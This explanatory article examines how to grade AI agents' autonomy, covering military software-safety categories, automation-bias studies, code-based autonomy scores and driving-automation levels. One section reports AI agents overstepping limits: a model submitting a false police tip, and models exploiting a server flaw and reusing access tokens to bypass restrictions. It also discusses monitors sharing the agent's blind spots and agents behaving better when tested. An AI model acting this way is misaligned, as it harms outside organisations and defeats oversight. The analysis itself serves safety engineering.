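# Setting Autonomy Grades for AI Agents from Demonstrated Behaviour Rather than Design

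## What is an autonomy grade, and how is it read off a design?

An autonomy grade is a rating of how much control software has over equipment or decisions that could hurt people. Safety engineers use the grade to decide how closely to examine the software before anyone relies on it. Software that can open a reactor's valves with nobody able to stop it needs a long and expensive examination, while software that prints the plant's holiday rota needs almost none. Engineers usually work out the grade from the design by looking at what the software connects to, who can overrule it, and what else could prevent a wrong output from causing an accident.

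The practice of reading a grade off a design grew up around software that people write line by line. A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training and which acts through tools or equipment to carry out a task. Its design documents record the role its makers intended, but in use the agent may hold more control than they describe. A rival proposal is to grade learned agents by what people observe them do, roughly as frontier AI companies do when they set capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards). Capability means what an agent can do when testers set it up to do its best. Propensity means how often the agent does something, under stated conditions, when it is free to do otherwise. An agent might be able to silence an alarm but do so only once in ten thousand runs, and a grade based on behaviour has to account for both facts.

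Military testers already deal with such systems. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a US manual on developmental test and evaluation, lists reasons autonomous systems are hard to test. One is that a system which takes physical actions without human control shifts responsibility for safety from its user to its designer, developer and tester. Another is that nobody knows how black-box AI components will perform in untried scenarios. The department's older method for grading software relies on design and is part of MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard that the Department of Defense (2012) applies to everything from munitions to infrastructure.

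### Why the standard grades control and not failure rates

In the standard, a hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. A mishap is the accident itself, an event or chain of events that unintentionally kills, injures or sickens someone, or damages equipment, property or the environment. For example, a corroded pressure vessel is a hazard, and its explosion is a mishap.

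For most hazards, engineers rate risk by combining how bad a mishap would be with how probable it is. A manufacturer with thousands of identical pumps in service can count how many seize each year. The Department of Defense rejects this method for software because most software serves one application, which leaves no comparable population to count. Its standard describes finding the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best". Engineers therefore still rate the severity of the mishap, but replace its probability with how much control the software has over the hardware.

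The grade determines how much work a team must do before it can assess the risk. It does not measure the risk itself, and the department warns readers twice against reading it that way. A function can have a great deal of control and still be very reliable.

### The five control categories

Engineers grade each software function separately, so one computer may run functions in several categories. The numbering is counterintuitive, since category 1 has the most control and category 5 has none. The designed category is the one a team assigns from its design documents.

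**Category 1 (autonomous)** covers software that controls hardware that matters for safety, where no person or device has a planned way to detect a problem and intervene before a mishap. The department notes that this category includes complex functions with many interfaces, parallel processors and tight timing.

**Category 2 (semi-autonomous)** software has the same sort of control, but there is time to intervene. The intervention must be planned in advance and carried out by a safety mechanism that is independent of the software. An independent barrier is a safeguard that can stop a mishap and does not fail for the same reasons as the software.

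Software that only displays information can also fall into category 2, semi-autonomous. It does so if it shows a warning on which an operator must act at once, and a blank or late screen would let the mishap happen. The note on such displays includes the assumption that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs, which, taken literally, means the operator has just enough time at best.

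In **category 3 (redundant fault tolerant)**, the software issues a command, but another "control entity" has to complete it. The definitions section doesn't define "control entity", though the phrase plainly covers a human operator. The system must also have redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition that the designers have defined, and those mechanisms must respond in time if the software fails. A confirm button without these mechanisms does not put a function in category 3. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions can also belong in this category, but only if several redundant mechanisms back it up.

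**Category 4 (influential)** software only provides information. An operator uses it to make decisions but does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.

**Category 5, no safety impact.** The software does not command anything that matters for safety, and it does not supply safety information or carry it between systems.

Almost all of these tests concern the software's surroundings: how much time there is, who else must act, and which interlocks exist. The notes mention the software's complexity, but not how well or how often it does anything. Two copies of the same program can properly receive different categories if they are installed in plants with different safeguards.

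### From category to workload

To turn a category into a set of tasks, a team also needs to know the severity of the worst mishap the function could contribute to. The Department of Defense uses four severity levels. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal mishap could make someone miss at least a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and a negligible mishap falls below that.

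Category and severity together give the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index in turn fixes the level of rigor, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and testing that the function needs:

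| Index | Minimum work | Risk on record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have judged the function irrelevant to safety | None |

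The choice of category affects the workload more in some columns than in others. If the worst mishap could be catastrophic, categories 1 and 2 require the same work, and the work first decreases at category 3, where the team no longer has to analyse the code. If the worst mishap is critical, each step from category 1 to category 4 reduces the work. If it is negligible, the first four categories all require the same safety testing.

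The last column of the second table shows that a programme may still be able to use software that has not met its required level of rigor. If a team leaves index 1 tasks undone, the programme has to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then chooses between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal case for someone with the authority to accept a high risk. A representative of the future users has to agree before anyone accepts a risk in the top two levels. Programmes may also replace the tables with their own if they get formal approval, although the department advises that a replacement should demand at least as much work.

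### When the grading happens

In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the then new standard, Smith (2012) traced its software section to a joint-services handbook of 2010 and a NATO publication of 2008. The category definitions match the handbook's. Smith reduced the process to four steps. Engineers start from a hazard they have identified, decide how much control the software has over it, look up the index and the tasks, and check whether the team has done them. If it has, the results are used to reassess the hazard's risk.

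A non-mandatory appendix to the standard gives guidance on when to take these steps. The team lists every function whose failure could contribute to a mishap, gives each one a category and an index, and traces it to the module of code that will carry it out. The team should negotiate the resulting criteria and write them into the development and test plans early in the project. That timing suits conventional software, because analysing a design is most useful while people can still change it. With a learned agent, however, the team may well settle the category before there is a trained agent to observe.

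Under the standard, mishap reports and user feedback may show, after a system enters service, that a known hazard carries more risk than anyone thought, and the responsible official must then accept the revised risk. The category stays the same. The software section calls for re-evaluating categories only when a team brings older software into a larger system made up of several others. A team could also reassign a category after seeing its software behave unexpectedly, but the section has no instruction to do so.

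### A worked example: the valve agent

Suppose a chemical plant installs a learned agent to run a reactor more efficiently. The agent reads temperatures and pressures and proposes a new valve setting on an operator's screen. The valve does not move until the operator confirms the change. The worst plausible mishap is that pressure bursts the vessel and kills someone. According to the design documents, a mechanical relief valve and a separate circuit that cuts the feed when the pressure passes a limit both work without the agent or the operator. A commercial plant does not have to follow a military standard, but its design is easy to grade with one.

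The agent is in category 3 because it issues a command that a person completes and, according to the documents, there are redundant, independent safeguards against overpressure. A death is possible, so the severity is catastrophic and the index is 2. The plant's engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and run in-depth safety tests, but they do not have to analyse the code.

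Suppose a reviewer looks harder at the safeguards and finds that the relief valve is too small for the flow the agent can command, and that the shutdown circuit uses the same pressure sensor as the agent. The agent hasn't changed and the operator still has to confirm every setting, but the function no longer qualifies for category 3 because its safeguards are not redundant and independent. It belongs in category 2 if some other independent barrier still has time to act, and in category 1 if nothing and no one does. In both cases the index is 1 and code analysis is added to the list of tasks.

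The plant's managers might argue the other way, since a higher category number means less work. They could say that the agent advises and the operator decides, which would make the function influential, with category 4 and index 3. The reply is that the operator only has to press one button for the agent's output to move the valve, so the output is a command awaiting completion. That reply would be weaker after a small redesign in which the agent only displayed a number and the operator typed it into a different panel. The agent would then look much more like an adviser, even if the operator copied the number exactly every time.

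The wording of the standard does not fully settle this second case. Category 4 covers information "of a safety-related nature", a term the standard defines as applying only to marginal and negligible mishaps. Information that bears on a fatal explosion would then be safety-critical, which suggests category 3. But the matrix includes a value for category 4 in the catastrophic column, so a team that wanted index 3 could argue for it.

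Once the tasks are complete, the plant may have to judge a specific defect. For example, testers might find that the agent proposes a dangerously high flow whenever one temperature sensor drops out. The Department of Defense's example criteria rate the risk of such a defect by how many independent, functioning interlocks or human actions remain between it and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. On paper, the valve agent has three: the operator, the relief valve and the shutdown circuit. The reviewer discredited the last two, which leaves only the operator and raises the risk from low to serious. The rating depends on whether each barrier is actually independent and working, and a drawing can show only that someone intended it to be.

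### The unfinished revision

The standard has no guidance on machine learning, and its custodians have known this for years. In January 2021 the headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F. Green (2023) quoted the draft's cover letter at a defence industry conference, in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. According to the letter, a successor was needed because software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. That assumption no longer held, and the existing guidance on AI was "woefully lacking". The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and set out some AI safety tasks for contractors. The AI criticality matrix and the AI criticality index, which would be used to decide how much scrutiny a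 learned agent needs, were unfinished.

The draft then ran into the larger question of whether the military should keep its own standard at all. In February 2021 defence standards officials decided to set up a joint working group that could recommend revising, partly replacing or cancelling MIL-STD-882E. US law requires federal agencies to use standards from outside government where that is lawful and practical. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 outside standards, found one serious candidate, and rejected it in December 2022. The candidate lacked a mandatory risk matrix, among other things, and its language would not bind a contractor. Officials then asked the group to canvass standards bodies more widely and list the gaps in the existing text.

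One amendment, Change 1, appeared during this time, in September 2023. It added provisions on reducing harm to civilians. Hales lists no edits to the control categories or the criticality matrix.

DeLuca and Vega (2024) write in *MIL-STD-882E*, a status report from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, that the group's technical members had found 62 gaps and ranked them by priority by October 2024. DeLuca and Vega did not break down the total, so it is unclear how many of the gaps concern AI. Officials had not yet decided whether to revise, replace or cancel the standard. If they chose to revise it, the Air Force would publish 882F in stages and then decide what to put into an 882G.

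MIL-STD-882F had not appeared by the summer of 2026. In June, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *MIL-STD-882E Change 1, Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) was still labelled "most current", and in August AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, listed nothing newer. A programme that grades a learned agent under the standard therefore still has only the five categories from 2012.

Some military offices have meanwhile started on their own rules. Green described guidelines by Bruce Nagy, a Navy systems safety engineer, with fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI functions, ranging from requirements through algorithm design to testing. A team chooses among them according to how much confidence it needs in the function's behaviour. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel reported that the safety office of the Army's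 Aviation and Missile Command had begun rewriting its software safety regulation for AI, including both the tasks and the criteria for grading a function's level of control authority. Mutuel also ranked AI roles, from systems that augment a person's abilities to systems whose decisions nobody can override, and expected the office to receive systems of every rank except the highest. Like the control categories, this ranking sorts systems by the role their designers leave for people.

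## How can an agent's real authority exceed its designed category?

The control categories in MIL-STD-882E assume that a plant or weapon runs as designed. They assume that a person who has to confirm a command will look at it first, that an operator who receives advice has other ways to reach a decision, that the team has listed the harm the software could do, and that an interlock will not fail for the same reason as the software. If one of these assumptions is false, the agent has more effective authority, meaning control over hazardous outcomes in actual use, than its designed category suggests. Effective authority can grow without anyone changing the software or the documents.

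### Approval without checking

The valve agent from the worked example was in category 3 partly because an operator has to confirm each new setting. Suppose the agent makes forty proposals a shift and the operator hasn't seen a bad one in six months. The operator may well be confirming them out of habit. If so, the agent in effect controls the valve, and the confirmation step only adds a short delay.

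Several experiments have measured how people respond to wrong advice from a machine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. One group saw the recommendations unaltered, while for the other group the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The planted errors affected the doctors' diagnoses even though they were free to ignore the chatbot. However, the averages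 don't show what share of the errors the doctors accepted, which a safety engineer would want to know.

An experiment on breast X-rays comes closer to that figure. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made twelve of the other forty wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right, the middle group 25%, and even the most experienced group only 45%. Some of those mistakes may have been the radiologists' own, but they were all trained to read mammograms and had the images in front of them.

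Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no such deference in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also from 2023. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants in the first two and 1,345 civil servants in the third. They compared how often participants followed a prediction from an algorithm with how often they followed one from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. This is good evidence against the idea that people are especially prone to defer to machines. But people who trust an algorithm no more than a human expert may still trust both too much, so the result is less reassuring about confirm buttons.

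How well an operator's approval works as a safeguard therefore depends on the operator's experience, on how often the machine has been right before, and probably on workload. Bruce Nagy, the Navy engineer whose guidelines Green described, wrote *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021) with Scot Miller of the Naval Postgraduate School. The paper lists operators who trust a system too much as one way that AI in weapons can fail, along with operators who trust it too little or ignore it, but it has no data on how common each failure is.

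### Advice with no second source

More care would solve the problem of habit, but it is not enough when the operator has nothing to compare the agent's output with. Software in category 4 (influential) is supposed to inform a decision that people could make safely without it. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, point out that in many applications the AI may be the only system that reviews the data. The person it advises can then only accept the advice or do nothing, and doing nothing may also be dangerous.

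Nagy and Miller's fictional test case shows how this can happen. Two robots have to deliver hazardous packages to one person, and giving a package to anyone else counts as a catastrophic mishap. A mission planner, built from several machine-learning methods, chooses the robots and the route and calculates statistics for each leg of the journey. A human user must approve both choices. In the version they analyse, the user's screen shows the planned route, the state of the robots and an estimated likelihood of success. A user who doubts the route can look at a map, but otherwise has to check it mostly against the planner's own figures.

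The same screen allows a better check at the point of delivery, where the user can verify the recipient by eye. A user who knows what the recipient looks like has information that the robot's recognition software lacks. But the user and the software presumably both depend on the robot's camera, so heavy rain could cause both to misidentify the recipient.

The valve agent could gain authority in this way over several years. In the redesign discussed earlier, the agent only displays a number, which the operator types into another panel. The first operators have run the reactor by hand and can see the raw temperature and pressure trends next to the agent's number, so they can tell when it makes no sense. Later the plant replaces the trend displays with the agent's summary, and the experienced operators retire. The new operators type in whatever number appears because they can't work out a different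 one. The agent still only gives advice, and its designed category is still "influential".

### Tools that reach past the hazard list

Grading under the standard starts from a hazard that someone has identified. That works reasonably well for software that can only open and close a valve, because engineers can list the ways the valve could be in the wrong position. An agent with a web browser or a command line can do much of what a person at a keyboard can. No team can list all its possible effects, because they depend on every site and server it can reach.

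*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* gives several examples of an agent's real authority exceeding its designed category. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it on 9 October 2026 after finding that Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended, both in tests and in internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

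In the best-known case, Anthropic told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. On 18 July the model came to a page that had a police tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

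The list of forbidden actions was a small, sensible hazard analysis that covered money, accounts and damage, but not false witness statements. The false tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had counted on the site's spam handling as a barrier.

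The other cases had a different cause. Anthropic attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, which means that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given, instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny describes three:

- Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis and could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.
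- Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token (a digital key) from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.
- Claude Mythos 5 also found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map. It used them to send requests straight to the server behind the map.

A designer would probably have described all three agents as systems that look up information. But the internet connection they needed for that also let them run commands on somebody else's server, which is a different kind of control.

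Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, first from cybersecurity tests and later from other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the company's disclosure to the police to 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's own account gives 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. A review this slow can help a company improve its next test, but it can't serve as the intervention that category 2 (semi-autonomous) requires, because that intervention has to come before the mishap.

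Anthropic responded mainly by changing the systems around the model. It cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It took some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and it is moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains Claude, but it acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough. When staff tested the company's new blocking software on the cases described, it stopped all of them. This is a weak test because the developers already knew those cases, and the next workaround may be different.

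Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the account omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts and the share of runs affected. The account is therefore good evidence that general tools can take an agent outside its intended role, but it gives almost no indication of how often this happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a rate for an earlier trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on and was testing the model without its usual cyber safeguards.

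Design documents are sometimes wrong about what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the connection to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. Anyone grading those agents from the documents would have concluded that they could not harm any outside system.

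### Barriers with the same blind spots

Categories 2 and 3 both depend on safeguards that are independent of the software. An engineer can find a shared pressure sensor, like the one in the valve example, by tracing wires. When the safeguard is a learned system, it may share a base model or training data with the agent, and a wiring diagram may not show this.

The two delivery robots are identical and use the same kind of network to recognise the recipient. Nagy and Sivapragasam describe its training data as synthetic side views of the recipient against synthetic backgrounds. A stranger with a similar profile who fools one robot will probably fool the other. The robots still look like separate checks on a diagram, because each stores its camera images in its own database and neither shares data with the other. If a team counted the second robot as a check on the first, their agreement would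 add very little evidence that the person is the recipient.

Suppose an agent misjudges 1 in 100 dangerous situations, and a monitor, tested by itself, also misjudges 1 in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in 1 situation in 10,000. But if they share training data, and as a result the monitor is wrong in 30% of the situations the agent misjudges, both will be wrong in 3 situations in 1,000, which is thirty times as many. Testing the monitor separately would not expose the problem, because it would still score 99%.

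AI companies already use models to check similar models. After a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic found that it had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included the fourth security incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for traces of internet use, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But if Claude tended to regard some workaround as normal, it might overlook that workaround when reviewing another Claude's transcript.

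There is no sign that this happened. The earlier miss occurred because the first search had not covered those transcripts. Staff noticed the gap while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

### The incentive to design down a category

All four failures matter more if teams have a reason to aim for a milder category, and teams building learned agents have one because index 1 comes with code analysis. One method Nagy and Sivapragasam mention is modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the result by itself. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of learned numbers, so such a method has little to test. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a team probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function.

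Until better methods of analysis exist, they advise teams to make the function less important to safety, either by reducing the severity of the possible mishap or by giving the function a less autonomous role. They consider category 3 the safest available for software that controls a catastrophic hazard, and teams that use it don't have to do the code analysis.

Adding a person removes the need to analyse the code only if the worst possible mishap is less than catastrophic. If the mishap could be catastrophic, a person who has time to intervene only moves the function from category 1 to category 2, where the team must still analyse the code. For these hazards, Nagy and Miller go too far when they write that if a team can add human involvement, the function's criticality falls and "no code check is required".

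There is a good case for the advice, because dropping an analysis that cannot work loses little safety and a real safeguard may add a lot. Nagy and Sivapragasam also want teams to ask whether they need machine learning at all. Teams that do should document how a person or conventional technology could check the function. If no check is possible, they should record the function's weaknesses and the source of its training data, and state whether outsiders will review that data.

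But the team gets the smaller workload as soon as the category changes, whether or not the new check works. The method that Nagy and Miller recommend does not establish whether the check works. An analyst breaks the job into steps, colours each step according to how well the machine and the person can do it, and looks for places where the person can observe, predict or direct the machine. Nagy and Miller admit that the colours are subjective. For the robots, the result is a list of seven screen functions, including manual control, an abort command and a switch from machine learning to a conventional method. Nagy and Miller did not measure whether users would use these functions in time. The warfighter is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, but Nagy and Sivapragasam write in a table of stakeholders that the warfighter assumes the AI is safe and does not know that it lacks safety rigour.

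A wrong category also affects who hears about the risk. If the team moves the function to category 3 and completes the index 2 tasks, it avoids recording the high risk that comes with unfinished index 1 tasks. Senior officials may then never learn that nobody could analyse the function's code.

Whether a milder category means less danger depends on what the team adds to earn it. If the chemical plant fits a relief valve large enough for any flow the agent can command, and gives the shutdown circuit its own pressure sensor, the vessel should survive a bad setting even when the operator approves it without looking. The plant could also use a conventional controller to refuse any flow above a safe limit, which would be a much stronger safeguard than instructing the agent not to exceed it. These changes justify the milder category because they reduce the risk.

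Suppose the plant adds a second confirm button for a supervisor, who sees the same screen as the operator. The design now includes another person, but the supervisor knows only what the agent displayed and that the operator agreed, so the risk has hardly changed. The result would be much the same if the plant renamed the agent's commands as recommendations, or added a monitor trained on the agent's own data.

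Many real checks stop some dangerous proposals and miss others, and a category doesn't show how many they stop. Suppose two plants have identical drawings, and the agent at each proposes ten dangerous settings a year. Operators at the first plant stop 45% of them, so an average of 5.5 get through each year. Operators at the second stop 99%, so an average of one gets through every ten years. Both agents receive the same category because the drawings are the same, but an engineer could measure the difference by inserting wrong proposals and counting how many the operators stop.

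## What can design documents and code settle without running the agent?

A plant needs a trained agent, trained operators and a safe place to test them before it can count how many wrong proposals the operators stop. Its engineers have none of these when they decide how many pressure sensors to order. They do have a design, and they can use it to grade the agent's autonomy while changing the plant still only requires changing a drawing.

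A design can also show what an agent can't do. If no wire, network or person connects the agent to the relief valve, it can't close that valve, whatever inputs it receives. The agent can't improve a grade based on the wiring diagram by behaving well in tests. A thousand test runs in which the agent left the valve alone would be weaker evidence, particularly if the agent can recognise tests and behaves better during them.

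Design grades are also easy to audit, because a second engineer can check the first one's work from the same drawings, without hiring operators or risking an accident. They also establish who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. If the documents make an operator responsible for confirming each setting, managers know whom to train, and an investigator can later ask whether that person had enough time and information to do the job.

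This is easiest to see in hardware such as valves and wires. In a software agent, the code around the model is the closest thing to a wiring diagram.

### Scoring an agent from its code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to grade agents by reading their orchestration code without running it. Orchestration code is the ordinary software that passes text to and from a language model, connects the model to tools and controls when the model stops. They tested this approach on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents.

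An inspector gives each of five attributes one of three scores. Two attributes concern impact, meaning what the system could do and where, and three concern oversight, meaning how far people can direct and watch it. The inspector determines most scores by looking for a particular setting, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". A system gets the highest score for actions unless its developer has explicitly switched code execution off, because an agent that can run code can do anything software can do.

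Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on a final score for each. Five were the most-starred GitHub projects that depended on AutoGen, and the researchers chose the other five, which they considered significant. The table gives the meaning of each score and, in brackets, how many applications received it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only (0) | Pre-set tools (2) | Any code (8) |
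| Impact: environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | Container that protects the host machine (2) | Access to the internet and the host machine (7) |
| Oversight: orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions (2) | Flexible, with a set end (5) | No set end (3) |
| Oversight: human input | Agents always consult the user (2) | User decides when to stop (1) | Agents never consult the user (7) |
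| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Half the applications (AutoGen Studio, Composio, Sibyl System, Letta and Langflow) got the highest score in all three of actions, environment and human input. They could run arbitrary code with access to both the internet and the local machine, and their agents never had to consult anyone. Cihon and colleagues learned this without the risk of running a system. They also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio's developers consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container, a sealed-off environment that protects the rest of the machine.

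The audit required few resources, but the raters often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because the actions available to an agent largely determine what harm it could do. Developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so no single setting lists everything the agent can do.

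The raters agreed more about human input (0.65), but the scores for it are harder to interpret. Even under "always", an agent may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one agent consults a person while the agents that carry out the work do not. Under the team's criteria, this mixture should get a middle score, but Dream Team got the highest score and GraphRAG the lowest. Cihon and colleagues offer code inspection as a complement to running agents, because inspection can't reveal behaviour that emerges only in use.

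### The user's role as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base a grading scheme on when an agent must involve its user. They define autonomy as how far an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised.

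Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user, each with controls that the design must include:

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Required controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and the agent helps on request | User manages the plan and invokes or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point | Transfer of control in both directions; shared view of progress |
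| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or the step is risky | Approval of consequential actions; conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and the user can read its logs | Emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues take one imaginary agent through all five levels to show that the choice of level is independent of capability. At every level, it has the same model, web browser, terminal and ability to run code, and receives the same request to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, it finds the data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report.

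They propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then test the agent privately. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

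The certifier does not take the developer's word for the design. It could skip the tests if the orchestration code blocks every command until the user approves it, because an inspector can confirm this by reading the code. But if the developer only wrote "ask before acting" in the agent's instructions, nobody can tell from the code whether the agent will obey, so the certifier has to watch it work.

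Feng and colleagues sketch a test of an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers then add help, round by round, until it reaches a chosen success rate. Its level depends on the least help it needs to get there. The test would correctly give a low grade to an agent that has to wait for approval, because that agent would stall in the first round. But an unrestrained agent with a weak model would also fail alone and get a low grade, which would rise if someone installed a better model. So the test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

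### Who decides a car's level?

Carmakers have used a grade based on design intent for years. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both while a person supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails, but works only in the conditions its maker designed it for, such as motorways. A Level 5 system has no such restriction.

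Makers assign SAE International's driving automation levels rather than measuring them because, according to SAE, no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a level. The level expresses how the maker intends the finished product to divide the work between person and system, and poor performance does not automatically change it. A Level 3 car is still Level 3 if the person in the driver's seat falls asleep, and that person still has to take over when needed.

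Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the difference between Levels 2 and 4 is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". A Level 4 prototype with a test driver looks the same from outside as a Level 2 car with an attentive owner. Koopman argues that makers can therefore choose their own regulation. Many US state laws cover only Levels 3 to 5, so a company can avoid them by putting a person in charge and declaring Level 2. He thinks this "Level 2 loophole" could even cover a robotaxi with no driving controls, if a remote supervisor watches it and nine other robotaxis.

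In 2021, selected customers were trying out Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" beta on public roads, under instructions to supervise it carefully. Widen and Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that states should class it as Level 3 or 4 because of what it could actually do. A post from Stanford CIS (2021), a law school research centre, cited California's law, under which the test is whether a vehicle can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The post concluded that Tesla's software could, although not yet safely.

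J3016 itself contains much of the reply to this criticism. The standard imposes no requirements and makes no judgement about safety, so legislators created the loophole by attaching duties to its levels. A maker also can't choose any level it likes. Under the standard, it is incorrect to class a feature as Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it, if the maker intends the finished product to be Level 4. Koopman (2021) relied on that passage in arguing about Tesla's software.

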